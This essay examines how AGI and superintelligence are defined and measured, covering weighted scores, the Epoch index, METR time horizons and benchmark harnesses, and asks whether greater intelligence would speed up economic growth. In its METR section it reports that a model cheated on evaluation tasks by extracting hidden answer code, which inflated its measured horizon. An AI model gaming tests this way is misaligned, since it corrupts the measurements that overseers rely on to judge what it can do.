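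Chilson and Schwitzgebel also object to using humans as the standard. Humans find language easy and abstract logic hard, have tiny working memories, and would fail at nearly all their plans in the deep sea. An AI system with a different design should have a different pattern of strengths and weaknesses, which they call strange intelligence. It may show superhuman insight and then make an error few people would make, sometimes within a single field. So neither a silly mistake nor a high IQ score proves whether a system has general intelligence. Even if IQ tests measure something broad in people, the evidence for that is a correlation within one species.

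Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect people to keep some advantages for as long as AI systems are built differently from brains. If they are right, machines may never satisfy Good's definition. Differences in design don't guarantee this outcome, since a system could be built very differently from a brain and still be better at everything. But their prediction makes Bostrom's looser definition of superintelligence more relevant, because it only requires a machine to greatly exceed people in *virtually* all domains. Applying this definition requires deciding how many exceptions to allow and how much each one matters, which brings back the problem of weights.

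*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) traces many disputes about AI to a disagreement about what intelligence is. Realists think it is one universal capacity that systems have to different degrees, while pluralists think it is a collection of capacities, each tied to a context. For example, a desert ant finds its way home by tracking the distance and direction it has travelled, which works well in an empty desert but would work badly in a forest full of obstacles. A realist would say that ants and people have different approximate solutions to the same problem, path planning, whereas a pluralist would say that they have different problems, so ranking ants against people makes no sense.

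When larger models do better at many tasks, realists therefore see progress towards general intelligence, while pluralists see improvement on particular benchmarks. Oldenburg and colleagues also point out a problem with pluralism. If every way of coping with an environment counts as intelligence, then every surviving species is intelligent and the word no longer distinguishes anything. Pluralists would do better to ask about more specific properties, such as how dangerous a system is.

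A forecaster doesn't have to settle what intelligence is. A score that combines several unrelated abilities can still be useful if it reliably predicts something people care about. The weights given to those abilities matter much more if the forecast is about when machines will pass the human level.

### A worked example

Imagine two AI systems, Alder and Birch, that take tests in three areas. A score of 100 means performance equal to a skilled person's.

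| | Mathematics and code | Planning and judgment | Work with other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 180 | 70 | 60 |
| Birch | 90 | 110 | 105 |

A software company might give mathematics and code half the weight and the other two areas a quarter each. Alder then scores 122.5 and Birch about 99, so Alder is above human level and Birch is just below it. A labour ministry might think that most jobs depend more on judgment and dealing with other people, and give mathematics and code 20% and the other two areas 40% each. Alder then scores 88 and Birch 104, so Birch is above human level and Alder is below it, although neither system has changed.

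Alder could also pass the ministry's threshold just by raising its score in mathematics and code from 180 to 240, without improving at judgment or at working with people. A forecaster who extrapolated Alder's average would then predict a date for human-level AI on which Alder was still much worse than people in two of the three areas.

Either of two changes would make the result less arbitrary. Researchers could require a system to reach 100 in every area, in which case neither Alder nor Birch would qualify under any weights. Or they could fix the tests and weights in advance, so that everyone could at least agree afterwards whether the event had happened. But they would still have to defend their choice of tests, and the date would depend on that choice.

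### Why definitions of AGI come apart

Definitions of AGI differ in much the same way as the company's and the ministry's weights. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, argued in 2026 that these differences used to matter little. If AI had progressed smoothly, say from the level of a mouse to a chimpanzee to a person, a system would have met all the definitions at about the same time. Progress has instead been jagged, with AI far above human level at some tasks and far below it at others. There could now be long gaps between the dates when AI does most cognitive tasks as well as people, does all of them as well, and learns new skills as efficiently.

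Toner points out that serious people claimed AGI had arrived in April 2025, in December 2025 and in February 2026, while others thought it was at least a decade away. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 that people might look back on that model as the moment AGI was created. The model's reported results are uneven. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of office tasks done on a computer. Scores on different tests aren't directly comparable, but far more people could do the office tasks than the mathematics.

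Toner recommends that anyone predicting radical change name the milestone they expect to cause it and explain why. Her examples include fully automated AI research, AI that adapts as well as people do, and AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips. She thinks "superintelligence" is still a useful term because it is far enough from today's systems that its ambiguity doesn't matter. That seems right for now, but she defines it roughly as being far smarter than people in most or all ways. If AI stays jagged, the difference between "most" and "all" will eventually matter for this term too.

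### Scores that rise together

The main reply to the pluralists is that scores on different tests tend to be correlated. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that schoolchildren who did well in one subject usually did well in others, and he proposed a general factor, *g*, to explain this. A common factor typically accounts for 40 to 50% of the variation in people's scores on a broad set of mental tests. Among language models, the share can be even higher, and *Observational Scaling Laws* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) found that one component explained about 80% of the variation across standard benchmarks. So if one model is much better than another at answering science questions, it is probably better at mathematics and programming too.

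The research organisation Epoch AI uses this pattern in its Epoch Capabilities Index. Each benchmark covers only a narrow range of difficulty, and models soon reach the top of it, so very few tests can compare an old model with a new one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, describes how to join the tests together. The model is

expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

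where C is the capability of the AI system, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores. Two AI systems that never took the same test can still be compared if a chain of other systems and tests connects them, much as chess ratings can compare players who never met.

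Capability (C) on this scale has risen in a roughly straight line over time, even though the model had no information about dates or computing power. This is good evidence that the index reflects something real about progress rather than noise from a few odd benchmarks. It also makes the index useful for predicting progress and detecting whether it has sped up. As with Elo ratings, a straight line can represent exponential growth, because equal steps in C multiply the odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor.

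But the index doesn't show that intelligence is one quantity. The method would give every system a single number even if the scores had little in common. Even a strong correlation between the scores doesn't show that one ability lies behind them. Among children aged five to fifteen, better readers also tend to run faster, because older children do both better. Similarly, AI developers have made newer models larger, trained them on more data and improved them at many tasks at once. One factor could then explain most of the differences between models even if the underlying abilities were quite separate.

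The index also has no built-in human level. Epoch could give people the same tests and calculate a value of C for them, but the formula would probably fit their results badly. A model that does worse than people on some easy tests and better on some hard ones can't be clearly placed above or below them on a single scale. Correlations among AI systems are a good reason to rank those systems against one another, but a much weaker reason to include people in the ranking.

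*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from decades of human test results. The list covers ten areas, including general knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, working memory, long-term memory and visual processing, and each contributes up to 10% of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored a little under 60%. GPT-5 did very well in mathematics but scored zero for storing new long-term memories.

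The cap on each area is an improvement over a simple average, because Alder's brilliance at mathematics could not make up for its poor judgment. A system reaches 100% only if it meets the standard in every area, so the weights don't affect whether it counts as AGI. But they do affect every score below 100%, so it would be unwise to extrapolate from 27% and just under 60% to a date for 100%. Hendrycks and his colleagues warn that a total can mislead, since a system with a score of 90% and no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia. The theory was also built to describe how people differ, so it may leave out abilities that nearly all people have and some machines lack.

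### METR's time horizon

METR's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. That unit makes it easier to interpret than an index. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures task difficulty. It doesn't measure how long the model works, and a model with a two-hour horizon usually finishes two-hour tasks several times faster than people do.

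METR calculates the horizon as follows. It hires skilled professionals to attempt more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks takes the geometric mean of their successful times. A model then attempts each task six times. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, the last step is a logistic regression that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. In symbols,

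P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b × log₂ t))

where t is the human time, a reflects how capable the model is, and b is how quickly its chances fall as tasks get longer. The chance of success is one half where log₂ t = a/b, so the 50% horizon is 2^(a/b). If b were 0.6, for example, the horizon for 80% success would be about a fifth as long.

The horizon is an exponential function of a/b, so small errors in the fit can become large errors in the horizon. This is manageable when a model succeeds at many tasks and fails at many others, because the results then closely constrain the point where the curve crosses one half. A very capable model fails at only a few of the longest tasks, and its horizon depends heavily on those few. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it included a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with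 its existing tasks.

In June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol showed how unreliable they could be. METR (2026) caught it cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. The model had, for example, extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
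|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest value is more than 20 times the lowest, and 11,400 hours is over five years of full-time work. Counting the cheating attempts as failures assumes that the model couldn't have solved the tasks honestly. Leaving them out removes all the data for several of the longest tasks, which are the most informative. Counting them as successes makes sense if all that matters is reaching the goal. Legg and Hutter's framework counts only reward, so an agent that got the reward by cheating would have succeeded.

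METR considered none of these values a robust measurement. It instead used scores from other benchmarks and the long-term trend to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models. This approach was sensible because benchmark scores rise together, and it did not require assuming that there is a single underlying intelligence.

METR has since published a harder set of tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented the new evidence in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), citing a report in The Information, writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

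For the same update, METR also tested models' judgment by asking them to design new evaluations of AI systems. Its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train models by trial and error on problems whose answers a computer can check, which helps explain why models have improved faster at programming and mathematics than at choosing a research direction. A time horizon based on checkable tasks could therefore keep growing quickly while judgment lags well behind.

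Even within software, how long a task takes people doesn't fully capture how hard it is for a model. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its horizon of a little over two hours therefore hid large differences between tasks of similar length. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields but at very different levels, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. Models also do substantially worse when people judge a model's work as a whole than when automatic checks score it.

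OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, updated in November 2026, offers similar evidence. AI agents working on their own succeeded at 79% of the company's research tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users. These tasks are all part of AI development at one company, so even "ability at AI research" combines quite different abilities.

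Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that benchmark horizons badly overstate what AI can do in real work. By his estimates, AI agents reached 80% success on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He also used the Epoch Capabilities Index to predict these horizons, with a rule of thumb that every five points on the index double the 80% horizon. The predicted horizons were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

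That rule of thumb offers some support for a common factor, since an index made from many tests predicts performance on METR's tasks. But the two kinds of horizon that Naam compares are timed differently. METR times professionals who are new to the task, and Naam notes that specialists who know the field might be as much as ten times faster. Adjusting for the full tenfold difference would shrink the gap to three- or fourfold, which is still large. That is about two doublings, which take well under a year at METR's recent pace. The gap might not close that quickly, however, because Naam finds that the horizon for real work at OpenAI has grown much more slowly than the benchmark trend.

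### Where the system ends

A model's score also depends on its harness, the software that passes information to the model, carries out its actions and may help it keep track of what it has done. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle environments designed to test how efficiently an AI system learns new skills. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it with the neutral Standard harness and 99.9% with a proprietary one called the Provider Adapter. Live Science reports that, with the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. OpenAI announced the 99.9% score and said that Astra had saturated the benchmark.

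The neutral harness is better for comparing different companies' models because it gives every model the same help. The proprietary harness better indicates what a customer could achieve if the same software came with the product. Letting a model use tools usually seems fair, though it might not if the tools were prepared by someone who knew what sort of problems to expect. If the harness counts as part of the system, some of the system's ability comes from its tools, and the line between cognitive ability and goal-achieving capacity is less sharp than Vinding's definitions suggest.

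The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, says that even a perfect score wouldn't prove that a system is an AGI, because closed puzzles with fixed rules lack the open-ended complexity of the real world. The two scores also cause a practical problem for forecasters. If two people had bet in the summer of 2026 on whether any model would reach 90% on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of September, both could now claim to have won unless they had agreed on a harness.

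## Whether more intelligence is enough to transform the world

Machines that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would transform the world quickly only if a shortage of intelligence were the main thing holding it back. Kelly called the belief that intelligence is the main constraint "thinkism" in *Thinkism*, a late 2008 post on his blog, The Technium. He accepted that a machine smarter than any person might well exist by 2045, but thought "not much" would happen the day after people recognised it.

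### Experiments and calendar time

Kelly was responding to a story in which a new superintelligence takes over the internet's spare computing power within hours. A few hours later it works out how to design artificial proteins, orders some by email from commercial laboratories, and within days has working nanotechnology.

Kelly objects that science needs experiments, and experiments take calendar time. Nobody could discover how cells age by reading everything biologists have published and thinking hard about it, because much of the necessary data doesn't exist yet. Researchers have to get it from living organisms, which take days, months or years to show a result. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. A simulated cell can run faster than a real one, but researchers still have to check it against real cells.

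Kelly's claim is narrower than the phrase "not much" suggests. He has no doubt that a superintelligence would speed up science, and he hopes the speedup would be significant. He denies only that the results would come at once. If he is right, the transformation would start when machines surpass people, and how long it took would depend on other things.

In a shorter version of the argument, *The Thinkism Fallacy*, Kelly adds that solving problems also takes imagination, perseverance, intuition, data and experience. Only data and experience help his case, because they have to come from the world. A machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would presumably have plenty of imagination, and it would persevere because it would never get bored.

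Michael Anissimov, a writer on superintelligence, answered Kelly at length in *Think Twice* (2013). He argues that a better mind needs less data to reach the same conclusion. In one study, half the participants recognised a portrait of Napoleon that was only six pixels by seven. People have also overlooked inventions for centuries when they already had everything they needed to make them. The Greeks and Romans could have made hot-air balloons, but the first recorded flight was in 1783. Lenses are at least 2,700 years old, but the microscope came more than two thousand years later.

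These examples show that past civilisations could have discovered a lot more from what they already knew. They are weaker evidence about the present, when millions of trained researchers are looking for such discoveries. Still, it would be surprising if people had now found everything that can be learned from existing data.

Anissimov also argues that a superintelligence could experiment much faster than people do. It could run many experiments in parallel, as drug companies already do with robots that test 1,536 compounds at a time. It could make experiments smaller, for instance by dropping a grain of diamond in a microscopic vacuum chamber instead of dropping weights from a tower. It could also choose them better, and perhaps learn from ten experiments what a lesser scientist would learn from a thousand. Once experiments had confirmed part of a model, it could simulate the consequences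 very quickly.

All of this would produce more results per year, but it would do less to shorten a sequence of experiments in which each depends on the result of the last. If researchers want to know whether a treatment still works after ten years, they must either wait ten years or find an early sign that predicts the outcome, and confirming that the sign is reliable takes a long study too. Faster thinking doesn't shorten these waits. Anissimov imagines a mind that runs ten million times faster than a human one. To such a mind, a cell culture that takes a day to grow would seem to take about 27,000 years.

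The superintelligence in Kelly's story solves protein folding in hours. A real system, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, later predicted the shapes of many proteins, in 2020, about as accurately as laboratory methods that can take months or years. This clear success for simulation depended on earlier experiments. AlphaFold could replace new ones because it had learned from about 170,000 structures that scientists had worked out by experiment over half a century.

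### Amodei's limiting factors

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, takes a position between Kelly's and Anissimov's in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He suggests thinking about the *marginal returns to intelligence*, meaning how much more people could achieve with a little more intelligence if everything else stayed the same. An air force needs both planes and pilots, and once it has run out of planes, hiring more pilots doesn't help much. Amodei lists five things that can limit the returns to intelligence in the same way:

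- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells, animals, machines and human conversations all run at their own pace, and many experiments have to follow one another.
- **The need for data.** Particle physicists have no shortage of clever theories, but they have too little data to choose between them.
- **Intrinsic complexity.** Some systems are so chaotic that even a vastly better mind could predict them only slightly further ahead.
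- **Constraints from humans.** Laws, habits and fears slow down technologies that already work, such as nuclear power.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, and a chip can hold only so many transistors.

Amodei thinks these factors heavily limit what intelligence can achieve at first, but that AI will gradually get around most of them, with physical laws the only absolute limit. An AI might replace a slow animal experiment with a laboratory test, design a better instrument for collecting the missing data, or help to reform the way clinical trials work. He therefore rejects both the idea that superintelligence would transform the world in days and the idea that it would add very little. He estimates that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years.

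Faster thinking alone could not accelerate medicine tenfold, because clinical trials often take six years or more. Amodei's estimate therefore depends on finding ways around these delays, and he has a reason to think this is possible. Trials are slow partly because most new drugs work only slightly, and detecting a slight effect takes many patients and a long time. Drugs that worked very well would get through trials faster.

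He gives the Covid-19 vaccines as an example of how fast this can be. Moderna chose the design of its vaccine in about two days in January 2020, and American regulators authorised it that December. Nearly all of those 11 months went on testing and manufacturing, as Kelly would expect. But the previous record for developing a vaccine was about four years, so biology did not cause most of the usual delay. Governments removed that delay by spending money, acting urgently and overlapping trials, which suggests that political will can ease some of Amodei's constraints more readily than intelligence will.

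### Two models of growth

Amodei and Kelly mostly discuss science. In 2022, Vinding, who distinguishes cognitive ability from the capacity to achieve goals, asked the same question about the whole economy. He described two simple models at opposite ends of a spectrum.

In the first model, human cognitive ability is by far the main bottleneck to economic and technological progress. Once machines surpass people at enough cognitive tasks, the bottleneck disappears and the economy starts to double every few months or weeks. Vinding places Good, Vinge and Bostrom close to this model. In the second model, cognitive ability is one important bottleneck among many, alongside energy, mining, manufacturing and scientific instruments. People have long used their best tools to make better ones, so technology has been improving itself for centuries as a whole network rather than as a single system. On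 this view, growth would continue much as before even if machines surpassed every human cognitive ability. Naam, who argues that benchmarks overstate what AI can do in real work, is close to this second model.

A forecaster who accepts the first model should track the share of human cognitive abilities that machines have surpassed, while one who accepts the second should track what the whole set of tools can achieve, since a brilliant new AI system would be only one addition to that set.

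Vinding finds the second model more plausible, and his evidence is mostly historical. Human brains have hardly changed in 20,000 years, yet the economy has grown enormously, thanks to better tools and culture that accumulates across generations. Computers have been far better than people at arithmetic since about 1950 and have taken over more and more cognitive work since. He argues that growth should have sped up if cognition were the main bottleneck, but world economic growth fell from over 5% a year in the 1960s to about 3% in the 2010s. The world economy has doubled about three times since 1960, and Vinding can find no earlier run of three doublings over which growth slowed.

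He also points to slower progress in hardware. The fastest supercomputer was about ten times slower than it would have been if the trend of 1993 to 2013 had continued. Electric motors, pumps and power lines are already around 90% efficient, so their efficiency can't improve much further. World energy use and world output have risen closely together, which suggests that explosive economic growth would require explosive growth in energy production.

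The evidence from brains is weaker than it looks. If brains have stayed the same for 20,000 years, we cannot learn from history what would have happened if they had improved. The number of people also rose several thousandfold over that time, so the total amount of human thinking rose with the economy. AI would add to that total, and could increase it much faster than population growth ever has.

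World population growth slowed from about 2% a year in the 1960s to a little over 1% in the 2010s, which explains perhaps half of the fall in economic growth rates. Some of the rest probably came from the end of Europe and Japan's unusually fast recovery from the Second World War. Economic growth per person has still slowed, so Vinding is right that decades of better computers have not brought a visible acceleration.

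But both models can explain this. If the economy needs many cognitive tasks, then once machines become superhuman at arithmetic, the tasks that people still do will limit growth. Growth might then stay steady for decades and speed up only when machines had taken over nearly all the tasks. Vinding acknowledges that some versions of the first model fit the evidence for this reason, and he calls each of his observations weak evidence on its own. Past growth rates are a good reason to doubt that gradual progress in software brings gradual acceleration, but they are much weaker evidence about what would happen if machines could do everything people do.

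### Elasticity of substitution

Vinding's models are qualitative, but Konrad Kording, who works on AI and neuroscience, and the economist Ioana Marinescu expressed a similar disagreement as an equation. In *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (2025), they divide the economy into a physical sector and an intelligence sector. The physical sector contains "effectors", such as an arm or an excavator's shovel, which change the physical world. The intelligence sector contains everything that people could do remotely, and it directs the effectors. A school, for instance, needs both a teacher in a classroom and good teaching materials. AI might greatly improve the materials, but the pupils would still depend on how well the teacher used them.

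Total output is

Y = [τ × P^ρ + (1 − τ) × I^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where P is physical output, I is intelligence output, τ is the weight on the physical sector, and ρ determines how easily one can replace the other. Economists usually convert ρ into the *elasticity of substitution*, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). It measures how far buyers switch towards an input when it gets cheaper. If the elasticity is 0.5 and intelligence becomes 1% cheaper relative to physical output, buyers use about 0.5% more intelligence for each unit of physical output.

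When the elasticity is below 1, the inputs are *complements*, and the scarcer one limits total output. When it is above 1, they are *substitutes*, and a large amount of one can make up for a lack of the other. Suppose that the two sectors have equal weights, that physical output stays fixed at 1, and that intelligence output rises:

| Intelligence output | Total output, elasticity 0.5 | Total output, elasticity 0.9 | Total output, elasticity 2 |
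|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 2.9 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 7.5 | 30 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 512 | Unlimited |

With an elasticity of 0.5, the first tenfold increase in intelligence raises total output by 82%, and the next by only 9%. No amount of intelligence can raise output to more than double its original level. Kording and Marinescu call this *intelligence saturation*. With an elasticity of 2, the same two increases together make output 30 times as large, and it can keep growing through intelligence alone.

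Any elasticity below 1 implies a ceiling on output, but in the column for 0.9 that ceiling is 512 times today's output, which leaves room for AI to transform the world. A forecaster therefore needs to know roughly what the elasticity is, not just that it is less than 1.

Kording and Marinescu's model depends on how easily intelligence output and physical output can substitute for each other. They take their main value from research on how easily American manufacturers substitute capital for labour. Estimates there range from about 0.5 to 0.7, which with equal weights would cap output at between 2 and 5 times today's level. But capital and labour don't correspond to physical and intelligence output, since a factory worker and a computer-controlled lathe each supply both. The borrowed figure is a reasonable starting point, but nobody has measured substitution between physical and intelligence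 output.

"Is Intelligence the Right Measure for Forecasting Transformative AI?" supports the idea of saturation with several kinds of evidence. Among the top few per cent of earners in one study, cognitive ability was slightly lower at higher incomes. A famous study of gifted children in California rejected two boys because their IQs were too low, and both later won Nobel Prizes. Research productivity has fallen by 8 to 10% a year, even though researchers have had far better computers. Information technology added at most about one percentage point to annual growth at its peak in the 1990s and 2000s, while computers improved much faster. In late 2024, generative AI saved American workers about 1.4% of their working time on average.

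This evidence is consistent with saturation, but most of it has other explanations. Success among top earners also depends on luck and inheritance, and differences within the human range are weak evidence about intelligence far beyond it. Ideas may be getting harder to find whether or not physical inputs are scarce. The small time savings in 2024 came from early chatbots that many workers had barely started to use. The record of information technology is the most persuasive evidence, since computing power rose by many orders of magnitude without a comparable rise in economic output.

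The model also depends on physical output growing slowly. Kording and Marinescu estimate that the price of AI for a given task halves about every six months. The amount of capital in the American economy, by contrast, grew by 3.4% a year between 1987 and 2024. The average industrial robot cost over $100,000 in 1995 and about $20,000 in 2025, so its price halved only about every 13 years. If these trends continue, intelligence will soon be abundant, and output will grow only about as fast as the physical sector does. But if AI made it possible to build robots and factories much faster, P would rise as well. Even with an elasticity of 0.5, a tenfold increase in both P and I would make the economy ten times as large.

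That possibility complicates the way Kording and Marinescu describe the debate. They suggest that economists who expect modest effects treat the two sectors as complements, while AI experts who expect explosive growth treat them as substitutes. But many people could agree that physical and intelligence output are complements and still expect explosive growth, because they expect machines to supply both.

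In the model, workers move into physical tasks as AI takes over intelligence tasks. If the amount of AI stays fixed, wages first rise because the economy is more productive, then fall because too many workers are competing for the remaining jobs. If the amount of AI doubles every six months, wages rise and then level off. So early wage gains would not prove that later automation will be good for workers.

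### Weak links in the American economy

Dividing the economy into two sectors is crude, because real production involves thousands of different tasks. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, the economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti model these tasks separately and use historical data to estimate how much they limit growth. This account follows the 29 March 2026 version, in which they warn that the numbers may change.

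In Jones and Tonetti's model, every task is essential, and people or machines can do it. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.3, so the tasks are strong complements. A task that improves slowly is a *weak link* that holds back total output, however good the other tasks become. Jones and Tonetti chose 0.3 partly because a review of many studies found that average elasticity between capital and labour. They also cite the share of business income that goes to computers, which fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3% even as computers became vastly more powerful. This is what one would expect if tasks are complements, since businesses then spend a smaller share of their money on a task once it becomes very cheap.

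The effect of unlimited software follows from the same idea. If machines became infinitely good at tasks that now account for a share *s* of the economy, output would be multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Software accounts for about 2% of American GDP. With an elasticity of 0.5, infinitely productive software would add about 2% to output, and with Jones and Tonetti's usual 0.3 it would add less than 1%. If machines became infinitely good at all cognitive work, which Jones and Tonetti put at a third of the economy, output would rise by half at an elasticity of 0.5 and by just under a fifth at 0.3. In the two-sector example, where intelligence makes up half of the economy and the elasticity is 0.5, output can at most double by the same formula.

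The 2% figure measures only the benefit of doing perfectly what software already does, with everything else unchanged. An AI that could write any program would also move new tasks from people to software and might help invent new products and machines. Jones and Tonetti present the calculation as a warm-up exercise and leave those effects to their full model.

To estimate how automation affected growth in the past, they start from total factor productivity (TFP), which is the output growth that more labour and capital do not explain. They divide it as follows:

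TFP growth = baseline + (capital's share of income × the machines' lead)

The baseline is how fast workers improve at their tasks, plus improvements from other sources. The machines' lead is how much faster machines improve than workers. For American private business from 1950 to 2023, the baseline was at most −0.1% a year, capital's share averaged 35%, and the machines' lead was at least 3.6 percentage points a year. Multiplying 3.6 by 0.35 and subtracting 0.1 gives about 1.2%, the actual rate of total factor productivity (TFP) growth. On these estimates, almost all of that growth came from machines improving faster than workers.

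Jones and Tonetti then imagine that no new tasks were automated after 1950, while machines kept improving at the tasks already automated. They calculate that at least 87% of TFP growth would have disappeared. Machines would have become extraordinarily good at a fixed set of tasks and made those tasks very cheap, after which further improvement would hardly have mattered. This suggests that the range of tasks machines can do matters more for forecasting than how far they exceed people at any of them.

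The estimates depend on an unusual measurement and on the assumption that the tasks businesses automate next use, on average, at least as much labour as the other tasks that people still do. Jones and Tonetti defend this assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people are often easy for machines. Long calculations, for instance, take people a lot of time, so businesses can avoid a large labour expense by automating them.

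No official statistics record the share of tasks that machines had taken over at each date, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far businesses had automated each one in each decade. Its answers imply that machines did about a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Jones and Tonetti had considered using research assistants, but the job would have been huge and hard to do consistently.

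Their own checks show that the results depend heavily on these choices. If the elasticity is 0.1 instead of 0.3, the share of growth lost by freezing automation falls from 87% to 57%. If it is 0.5, the share rises to 134%, which would mean that productivity fell. If ChatGPT's estimate of the pace of automation is double the true pace, the minimum value for the machines' lead drops from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1, and they report no figure for lost growth in that case. There is therefore little reason to trust 87% as a precise figure.

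The headline result has also changed between versions. In the January 2026 draft, freezing automation removed "essentially all" TFP growth. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk the two economists gave in February, put the share of past growth due to automation at around half. Some of the difference may come from what people mean by "due to automation". In the model, a business switches a task to machines as soon as they cost the same as workers, so the switch itself adds nothing to growth. The gain comes afterwards, as the machines keep improving.

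### Two simulations of the future

For the future, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. New ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the larger economy pays for more research. They run this feedback loop with two different assumptions about how fast machines improve:

| | Machines improve as they have in private business | All machines improve as they have in the computer industry |
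|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead over workers | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Growth at the start | 2% a year | 4.2% a year |
| Later growth | 2.5% a year by 2075 | 9.6% a year by 2040 |
| Result if machines can eventually do every task | No explosion for at least 75 years | Infinite income shortly before 2060 |

Infinite income is impossible, so this result means that growth keeps speeding up until some constraint outside the model stops it. If people must always do 3% of tasks, neither simulation produces an explosion, and growth eventually falls back towards the rate at which people improve.

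Growth speeds up in both simulations, but slowly. In the first, income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than if growth had stayed at its initial rate. Whether machines will eventually do every task or only 97% of them makes almost no difference to growth for the next 75 years. A growth forecast for this century could therefore be right even if the forecaster was wrong about whether growth would eventually explode.

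The second simulation is less of a forecast than its dates suggest. It starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2% a year, about twice the usual US rate. The explosion near 2060 is better read as one that comes about 40 years after machines of every kind start to improve as fast as computers have. If that improvement began in 2030, the explosion would come closer to 2070. If AI improved machines faster than the computer industry ever did, the explosion could take much less than 40 years.

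The first simulation is also very close to the boundary between growth that settles at a steady rate and growth that eventually explodes. Jones and Tonetti calculate a number for how strongly growth feeds back on itself, and growth eventually explodes if that number is above 1. It is 0.95 for private business and 2.06 for computers. By their approximate formula, raising the yearly pace of automation in private business from 1.7% to 1.8% would push the number above 1, and the 1.7% figure comes from ChatGPT's estimates. Such a small change would make little difference this century, but because it would be enough to cross the boundary, the historical data aren't enough to determine whether growth will eventually explode.

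### Replies to the weak-links argument

The economist Dominic Coey published the most detailed reply, *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), on 11 March. He was responding to the January draft, in which output was only 4% higher by 2040 and 19% higher by 2060 than it would have been without the acceleration. The March version has the same basic equations and a smaller gain by 2060, so his objections still apply.

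Coey thinks the model is a very reasonable account of the past but contains nothing specific to AI. In the model, a single stock of ideas improves machines at every task. But somebody can get rich by automating a task that holds back a whole industry, so inventors should concentrate on those tasks. The model captures part of this, because rising wages make machines worth using for more tasks, but researchers in it cannot choose which tasks to work on.

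Coey also doubts that relationships estimated from the past 40 years or more will survive AI. Scientists with AI tools might find it easier to build on earlier discoveries and choose promising experiments, which would change the equation for research. He has the same doubt about the elasticity, which economists estimate from periods when the relative cost of labour and machines changed gradually. Nobody has seen how businesses would reorganise if intelligence became a thousand times cheaper, and given enough time they might find ways to do without tasks that now look essential. But the past relationships could overstate AI's effect as well as understate it, and Coey does not offer a competing estimate.

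He also suggests adding digital workers to the model as a third way of doing a task, alongside people and ordinary machines. Companies could invest in more digital workers, so the slow growth of human labour would limit the economy less. This would make a large difference to tasks that people do on a computer, but much less to plumbing or nursing, where Kording and Marinescu's distinction between physical and intelligence tasks still matters.

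The investor and blogger Peter McCluskey expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, because he thinks robots will be able to do general physical labour about as well as a typical person by around 2030. Jones and Tonetti's examples of tasks that people may still do for decades include calming a patient with dementia at night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. McCluskey predicts that by about 2030 machines will be more productive than people at whichever of these tasks growth depends on. He would still expect weak links after that, such as energy, but not human labour.

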